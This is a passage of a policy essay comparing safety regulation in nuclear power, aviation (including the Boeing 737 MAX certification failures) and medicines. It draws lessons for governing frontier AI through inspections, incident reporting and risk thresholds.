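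In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's leaders for the culture that allowed it. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to a chronology by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) recorded that in March the company announced a new president and the coming retirement of its chief executive. Trout, citing Rees, credits INPO with bringing down Austin and the chief executive by leaking damaging information to the NRC, but in the letter Pate openly asked the company to pass the information on.

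It is hard to say which body deserves more credit for the change of leadership. INPO gave the most damning account of the managers, but by then the plant had been closed for nine months and was losing money. The earlier warnings, given privately while the reactors were running, had achieved much less.

The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest the NRC had imposed up to then, but it made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total. The power to withhold permission to run an expensive machine is a far bigger threat to a company than a fine of that size.

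Trout also draws on work by Rees and the legal scholar Neil Gunningham, who argued that INPO needs a continuing threat of tougher regulation to stay effective. The theory of self-regulation predicts something similar.

### Safer plants, many causes

American reactors have become much more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced over 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Output has stayed high since, though emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

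These figures are mostly INPO's own, and they measure ordinary reliability better than the risk of a catastrophe. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a fleet of 94 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years on average.

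INPO also cannot take all the credit for the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Operators gained decades of experience, engineers replaced unreliable parts, and some of the worst plants closed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's head of industry strategy gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. INPO inspected every American plant, which left no uninspected ones for comparison.

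In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman tested whether the pursuit of profit makes nuclear plants less safe. From the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change over the same years at plants that were not. Her measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

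The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so an owner who sells electricity at market prices has good reason to prevent one. Hausman's study is limited because the plants that were sold were not a random sample, and her measures may miss changes in the risk of a very rare accident. The NRC and INPO also monitored both groups of plants throughout. The study is therefore good evidence that profit and safety can go together under strong oversight, but it doesn't show what would happen without that oversight.

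AI companies may have the opposite incentive. A faulty reactor stops making money, but a model that gives dangerous help to a few users can keep making money from all the others.

### Davis-Besse and the NRC's independence

Both INPO and the NRC failed at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

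The industry had known for years that such leaks could corrode steel. The damage took years to develop, so INPO would have visited several times in that period. Its 2007 report stated that no station had received a 5, the lowest rating, for over a decade, so INPO cannot have given Davis-Besse a 5 while the hole was growing. INPO did not begin special visits to look for this type of corrosion until 2003. It had been founded to share warnings, but people at the plant did not act on the one available to them.

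The NRC had come close to finding the hole earlier. In late 2001, after cracks appeared at similar plants, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner expense had played a large part in the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, this looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the NRC favoured the company but still insisted on the inspection that exposed the hole, so the public was safer than it would have been without the regulator.

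Since 2025 the pressure on the NRC has come from the White House. That May, President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the model it uses to estimate harm from low doses of radiation. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Congress had already told the NRC to modernise in 2024. Supporters of reform argue that slow licensing prevents useful plants from being built. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a non-profit that wants cheaper and more reliable energy, describes the changes as part of a long history of attempts at reform.

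Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object that the government is weakening tested safety principles before it has good replacements. They say AI companies are partly to blame because their claims to need power urgently have added to the pressure on regulators. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warns that the industry itself would suffer if people stopped trusting the NRC. Confidence in Japan's regulator collapsed after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has not fully recovered.

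The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) identifies a weakness in that argument, which is that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined the programme for reactor suppliers run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. INPO's inspections may justify lighter regulation of the old utilities, which all belong to it, but not of newcomers that stay out.

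### Who can refuse a waste site

The public has had little part in how reactors run, but in some countries it has had power over where nuclear waste goes. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act lets the local council refuse a waste repository. In 2000, the council of Eurajoki, which already had reactors nearby, voted 20 to 7 to accept one. Parliament approved the project the next year, and the builders received a construction licence in 2015.

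Sweden's nuclear waste company first searched for sites with little local support behind it, and met protests. It then asked for volunteers, but two northern municipalities rejected it in the 1990s. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had reactors. The local council could have vetoed the repository but approved it in 2020, and the national government approved it in 2022. Canada's waste organisation promised to build only where the host communities were willing. In 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to go ahead. The project still needs a licence from the federal regulator.

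In the United States, Congress had planned to compare several sites for nuclear waste, but in 1987 it told the Energy Department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The state kept opposing the project, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped the funding. The NRC reported in 2026 that the licensing case was still suspended.

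These four cases suggest, but do not prove, that a real right to refuse can make it easier to win local consent. The Finnish and Swedish host communities already had reactors and the jobs they bring, while Nevada had no nuclear power plants and a history of nuclear weapons tests. People in the three countries may also have already trusted their governments more.

A local vote in favour of a repository also cannot establish that it will hold its waste for 100,000 years. Nor does a favourable safety review guarantee political support. In 2015 the NRC's staff concluded that the Yucca Mountain design met most of the safety requirements, though the Energy Department lacked some of the necessary land and water rights. The project had already failed politically, and the review did not revive it.

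Sweden offers some evidence that participation can improve the technical work. The national nuclear waste fund gave environmental groups money to review the plans. The groups took up researchers' doubts about whether the copper canisters would corrode, and in 2018 a court asked for more evidence on this before the government decided. This arrangement resembles the third seat that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, with public money to pay for it. It produced better evidence about the canisters, but it will take a very long time to learn whether it made anyone safer.

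A referendum can give the public even more power, but with less information. In November 1978, Austria held a national vote on whether to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never started. The vote removed any risk of an accident there, but it did not show whether the plant was well engineered. Some people may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had tied his own future to the result. Austria also had to get electricity from other sources, including coal, which has its own dangers. The vote's main achievement was legitimacy, because both sides had to accept a decision that the whole country had made.

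A government can ask the people who live near a proposed nuclear waste site for their consent. People can also object to a data centre in their town, but those who use an AI model or are harmed by it could be anywhere, so a local veto would not give most of them a say.

### Could AI companies inspect one another?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that industry bodies can help govern frontier AI. They draw on nuclear power and aviation, where an industry safety team has a similar role. Two AI bodies already existed when they wrote: the Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading developers, and a consortium set up by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such bodies can use companies' expertise and resources without overburdening them. But Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators,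 so they are not proposing that companies do the job alone.

The history of INPO suggests that an AI version would depend on conditions that the nuclear industry met and AI companies may not. One condition is that the companies share a fate. Trout thinks AI companies do, because a disaster at any developer could destroy public trust in all of them. But he doubts that the Frontier Model Forum is anywhere near ready to police them.

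AI companies may also have less of a shared fate than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so customers frightened by Three Mile Island could not switch to another supplier. A customer who loses trust in one AI model can switch to another the same day, so one company's accident might help its rivals. It would hurt the whole industry only if people blamed the technology or the government imposed new rules on all developers. The utilities also founded INPO after an accident had happened, whereas AI companies would have to act because they feared one.

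Companies would also have to let competitors' staff look at their systems. A utility gave away little when another utility's engineer watched its control room, since the two rarely competed for customers. An engineer from one AI company who examined another's unreleased model might learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO forbids members to use its information for commercial advantage, but an AI company might reasonably doubt that a competitor's engineer could forget what he had seen. Permanent inspectors who work for no developer would reduce the problem, but they would lack some of the up-to-date knowledge that makes peer inspection valuable. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree on when to release a product can look like a cartel.

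To get around several of these obstacles, Trout proposes that the government legally require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer like NEIL, which would then inspect them. Every company covered by the rule would have to take part, and their cooperation on safety could gain some protection from competition law. But the insurer would have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research.

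Even a very good AI inspectorate would need someone to turn to when a company ignored it. INPO could send its letter about Peach Bottom to an agency that had already closed the plant and could keep it closed. The European Commission has a comparable power over AI models, but no US federal regulator does. Peach Bottom kept running through 27 months of private warnings, and in that time an AI company could release several generations of models.

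## Aviation: delegated certification and shared accident data

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. This is a form of pre-market approval, but the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Airlines, manufacturers and pilots also share information about their mistakes, largely by choice. Flying has become extremely safe under this mixture of law and voluntary effort. Yet in 2018 and 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because of a system that the FAA had certified without understanding.

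### One in a billion

The FAA's rules require more severe failures to be rarer. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A "major" failure, one that makes the crew's work harder but that they should be able to handle, must happen less than about once in 100,000 hours.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures. To keep the accident rate from rising, they could allow each failure to happen at most once per billion hours.

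No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If one false reading could cause a crash, the design misses the target by a factor of 10,000. If a crash requires two such sensors to fail in the same hour, and they fail independently, the rate is one in 10 billion and the design passes. The result therefore depends on whether the failures are independent and on who decides whether a failure would be catastrophic.

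The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and under delegated certification the person who checks it for the FAA is often one of the manufacturer's employees. The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created a programme that lets whole companies act for it, not only approved individuals. Companies were meant to check familiar, low-risk features while the FAA concentrated on new or critical ones.

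### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft.

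The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a false activation in normal flight, so it rated the hazard as only "major", which allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

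Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this.

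In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the tail about four times as far. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the changes.

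Some of the people who were supposed to act for the FAA knew more about the risks of MCAS than the FAA did. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about this test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations. These warnings stayed inside Boeing, and the rules did not always require anyone to pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

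On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention cutting the power. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

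The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

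### Capture or ignorance?

The House committee blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Its best evidence of capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. With MCAS, however, the FAA's problem was closer to ignorance than leniency, because it had not heard of the change, though it had chosen to depend on Boeing for that information.

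Other inquiries focused more on the procedures. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported the inspector general's later finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, concluded more broadly in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that as systems become more complex, rules cannot anticipate every way they might interact. An aircraft can therefore comply with every rule and still be unsafe. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX.

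Even when the FAA tested the repaired aircraft itself, Boeing inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of pilots' reactions, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose information about safety-critical systems to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The law also penalizes managers who interfere with those employees, and it restricts delegation of critical new features until the FAA has reviewed them. These measures address what went wrong on the MAX. But Congress kept delegation, so the FAA still depends on people whose careers are at Boeing.

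### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a three-month-old 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair some rivets but had not recorded opening it, so nobody inspected it after they closed it.

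The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blamed Boeing for the accident and criticised the FAA for failing to make the company fix a known problem with records. It also found that Boeing's safety management system, a programme for spotting risks before they cause harm, was inadequate. The programme was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight. The 2020 law required the FAA to make such programmes compulsory for manufacturers, but it did not issue the rule until April 2024, three months after the accident.

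Delegation does not explain this failure very well, because FAA staff, not Boeing, issued the Alaska Airlines plane's airworthiness certificate. Each new aircraft needs one at the end of production, and in 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's power to issue them for the MAX. A final inspection was unlikely to reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall. Inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the problem on the factory floor, watching how Boeing recorded its work.

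The FAA used this argument when it began to return the power to issue certificates to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said freed inspectors to watch production. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for every new MAX and 787. Over the previous eight months, the agency had found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own.

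Alternating the weeks was a sensible experiment of a kind few regulators try. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them. Eight months of inspections also cannot show whether Boeing's staff would report a serious fault if doing so would delay a large order. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that the NTSB thought both Boeing and the FAA had improved since the accident but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

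### The case for delegation

An airliner has millions of parts, and the people who know most about them work for its manufacturer. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to check everything itself. Many would have to come from the industry, and their knowledge would start to go out of date once they left it. Regulators in other countries delegate certification work for the same reasons. A committee that the US transportation secretary appointed after the 737 MAX crashes concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it.

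The safety record also counts in favour of delegation. In the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited FAA certification with a major role in this kind of record, though it took no position on whether the current form of delegation was desirable. The FAA delegated more over the same period, so delegation did not prevent this improvement, but it may not have caused much of it, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved.

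Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, that the agency was moving too many engineers from early review to later audits. They argued that a company under financial pressure would sometimes misjudge its own designs. The two sides disagree mostly about which tasks to delegate. If a manufacturer wrongly describes a critical feature as routine, the FAA may delegate the check it most needs to do itself.

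Weak penalties made this worse. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, some of them about employees who had acted for the company when they should have represented the FAA. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the previous five years. The grounding of the MAX lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion. As at Peach Bottom, the stoppage cost the company far more than the fine.

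### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's, just as nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about Davis-Besse.

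The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and publish reports in a database. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

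The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who report their own violations. It will not fine them or suspend their licence if it later discovers the violation, as long as they reported it within 10 days, did not commit it deliberately and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. This gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes without excusing recklessness.

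Such reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people don't report what they see. Someone also has to act on the warnings. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that official data already contained more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021, 85 of them very close. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

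Immunity is riskier when it protects companies. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine by disclosing a violation and correcting it immediately. In 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it broke the programme's rules by continuing to fly them, which a friendly FAA supervisor allowed. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

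### A voluntary safety team

Two crashes in May and July 1996 killed 340 people in the United States. The next year a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights 80% by 2007. CAST studied past accidents, estimated how many deaths each possible remedy would have prevented, and chose the most promising remedies. Its members then agreed to adopt them, usually without a legal order.

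CAST reported that the risk had fallen by 83% by 2008. It calculated the risk by adding up the share of people on board who died in each crash and dividing the total by the number of flights. In 2010 it set a new target of halving the remaining risk by 2025.

Simpson and colleagues regard industry bodies such as CAST as key to aviation's improvement. CAST probably helped, because it brought together people who could compare accidents across companies and install the remedies. But part of the fall in deaths would have happened anyway, because it started from an unusually deadly period. The government also helped directly when the FAA required one of CAST's first measures, equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The same fall in deaths is used as evidence for delegated certification, confidential reporting and CAST, but they cannot each be responsible for all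 of it.

### What victims' families changed

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded wrongly when the aircraft was about to stall. The victims' families went to Washington repeatedly, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that reflected many of their demands. It ordered new rules on pilot fatigue and a database of pilots' training records. It also required co-pilots to hold the same class of licence as captains, which usually takes 1,500 hours of flying. Some co-pilots had previously started with about 250.

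The database was clearly connected to the crash, because Colgan had not known about all the flight tests its captain had failed. The case for the 1,500-hour rule is weaker. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours, and regional airlines argue that the rule makes pilots scarce without making them better. The families got the law changed, but that does not show that each change made flying safer.

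Relatives of people who died on the MAX also helped secure reform. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, testified to the House committee, and other families lobbied for the 2020 law. They had less success in court. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a settlement that let it avoid trial for deceiving the FAA. A judge later ruled that the passengers were legally victims of that crime, which gave their families a right to be heard. Many relatives wanted a trial, but the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

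The public had no comparable influence before the crashes. Passengers could not object to MCAS, because even the pilots did not know it existed. Even if a passengers' group had held the third seat that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, it would have seen only what the FAA saw, which did not include the redesign. To be useful, the group would have needed a right to see Boeing's internal test results, or a safe way for Boeing's engineers to contact it.

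### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares how four industries and AI decide what is safe enough. In all four industries, public authorities define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove that they meet it.

| Field | Who sets the acceptable risk | An example of the standard |
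|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulators | In the US, damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 reactor-years |
| Food | National and EU authorities | Maximum pesticide residues |
| Medicines | National and EU authorities | Benefits to patients must outweigh the harm |
| Aviation | National and EU authorities | Critical system failures less than once in a billion flight hours |
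| Frontier AI, October 2024 | Each company | Dangerous capabilities named in its safety framework |

Behrens and Özcan call the situation in AI an "inversion" of normal practice, because companies both set the limit and judged whether they had met it. Since then the EU has begun to enforce rules for the most capable models, but American companies still largely choose their own limits.

A public limit can be set without a number. British nuclear operators, for example, must show that reducing a risk further would cost far more than it was worth. Behrens and Özcan also recognise that choosing a limit means weighing costs and benefits, and they want groups representing the people affected to take part. Their comparison covers who holds which power, but not how many accidents followed. It is risky to rely on the limit alone. The government had set a strict one for the MAX, but Boeing decided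 which failures counted as catastrophic.

### Could AI use the same methods?

Aircraft engineers calculate a failure rate by combining the known failure rates of separate parts. An AI developer would struggle to do this because a large AI model has no separate parts with known rates. For software, aircraft engineers require stricter methods of writing and checking when a fault would be more dangerous, and they do not usually assign a failure rate.

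Developers can instead test the whole model. If it passes a million independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below three in a million. With a billion uses a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, but people who want a model's help with an attack will search for requests that the testers missed. A second model that checks the first may not protect as well as a second sensor does, because models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes.

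Someone would also need to investigate AI accidents. The NTSB can criticise both Boeing and the FAA because it neither builds aircraft nor certifies them. It cannot order changes, but it publishes its findings, and the FAA has to respond to its recommendations. Its investigators rely on flight recorders and wreckage. The equivalents for an AI accident would be records of what the model did and a preserved copy of the version involved. Without a legal duty to keep both, a developer might replace the model and delete the records before investigators asked for them.

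Near misses are even harder to collect reports on. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but many useful warnings would come from events that harmed nobody. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposes a confidential database for AI professionals and another for users and others affected by AI. Engineers might well use one if it protected their jobs. Companies have more to lose, since a report could help a rival, a regulator or someone suing them. Removing names would do little to hide a company's identity, because frontier AI has so few leading developers that a description of the incident might be enough to identify the one involved.

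Limited immunity could make companies more willing to report problems, but Southwest's case suggests some conditions. The developer would have to fix the problem quickly and withdraw the model in the meantime if it was dangerous, and someone other than the developer's usual supervisor would have to check that it had done so. Companies immune from fines should still have to compensate people they harm, because this gives them more reason to prevent the next accident.

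## Medicines: proof before sale and pressure from patients

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and works. This is the best-known form of pre-market approval, and people who want a strict regulator for AI often cite it. Before the FDA had this power, a doctors' association ran a voluntary approval programme, so readers can compare voluntary and compulsory approval in the same industry. Patients later changed how the FDA used its power.

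### The doctors' seal of acceptance

Patent medicines, branded remedies that often had secret recipes, grew from 28% of the American drug market in 1880 to 72% in 1900, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked the federal government to evaluate new products, without success, and in 1905 it founded its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Manufacturers paid a fee, AMA chemists checked the ingredients, and the council judged whether the product was safe and whether its claims were exaggerated. Only products that passed could carry the AMA's Seal of Acceptance or be advertised in its journal.

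Doctors ran the council, so it was more independent of manufacturers than INPO is of nuclear operators. It kept many dubious adverts out of the journal, and the FDA later adopted some of its methods, such as laboratory analysis and advice from outside specialists. But the AMA did not let the council require clinical studies, and the council could not afford them itself.

The AMA also had no power over companies that did not want the seal, or over other journals that would take their money. It asked other medical journals to refuse adverts for remedies that the council had not passed. One editor called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable" in *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908). A company that sold directly to the public hardly needed medical journals. In 1955 the AMA ended the programme, and its advertising revenue then rose sharply.

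### Two disasters and two laws

The first federal drug law, in 1906, dealt mainly with false labels. A later amendment banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a useless diabetes remedy that some patients took instead of insulin. The seller produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched them with the same customers' death certificates. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

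In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

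The AMA had never approved a liquid form of the drug and knew of no Massengill products, according to Appalachian History (2019), a local history site. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the AMA warned the public but could not recall the drug. The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they and local officials recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal case.

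The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a limit the agency could extend to 180.

Under this law an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. In Europe and elsewhere, the drug caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. But the law barely restricted the use of unapproved drugs for research. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and that about 20,000 patients took the drug. Doctors did not have to tell patients it was experimental. The drug caused deformities in at least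 ten American babies.

The 1962 drug amendments made companies get the FDA's permission before they tested a drug on people, and in most cases made researchers get the patients' consent. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, objects that the main changes concerned effectiveness and that it knows of no published study showing that drugs have become safer since. The lack of such a study is a real gap in the evidence, but the rules on experimental use did address the way thalidomide had reached American patients.

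In both 1937 and 1962, Congress was already considering a reform bill when the disaster happened. Reformers had identified the weaknesses in the law but could not get enough votes until people had died or been severely injured.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

Under the modern system, the company has to produce the evidence at each stage, and the FDA can stop it from going further. The trial sizes and lengths below come from *Safe before sale* (2023), in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied whether the FDA's methods would suit AI.

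| Stage | Who takes the drug | Typical length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Animals | Varies | Is it safe enough to try on people? |
| Phase 1 trial | Fewer than 100 people | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| Phase 3 trial | Up to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Does it work in a larger group, and what other harms appear? |
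| FDA review | Nobody new | Often 6 to 12 months | Do the benefits outweigh the harms for the stated use? |
| Monitoring after sale | Anyone with a prescription | As long as it is on sale | What did the trials miss? |

Before the first human trial, the company gives the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial, and an ethics board reviews the plan. The most reliable trials are randomised and compare the new drug with an older drug or a placebo, which has no active ingredient. Neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which, so their hopes cannot affect the results. FDA staff then examine the data and can inspect the company's records and sites.

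Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one such injury.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one. Longer trials catch more harmful drugs but keep useful ones from patients for longer.

In this invented example, ten new drugs await approval. Nine would each save 100 lives a year. The tenth would kill 1,500 people before anyone noticed, and nobody knows which drug it is. Another year of trials would identify it. Waiting would lead to 900 deaths and prevent 1,500, so the trials are worth the delay. If each useful drug saved 200 lives a year instead, waiting would lead to 1,800 deaths, more than it would prevent. Waiting would also do more harm than good in the original case if the trials had only a 50% chance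 of finding the harmful drug, because they would then prevent only 750 deaths on average.

Regulators get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Relatives of people killed by a harmful drug can testify to Congress, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a useful drug had arrived a year earlier. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to delay approval, even when a company is losing sales and wants a faster decision.

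### Did the 1962 law keep useful drugs away?

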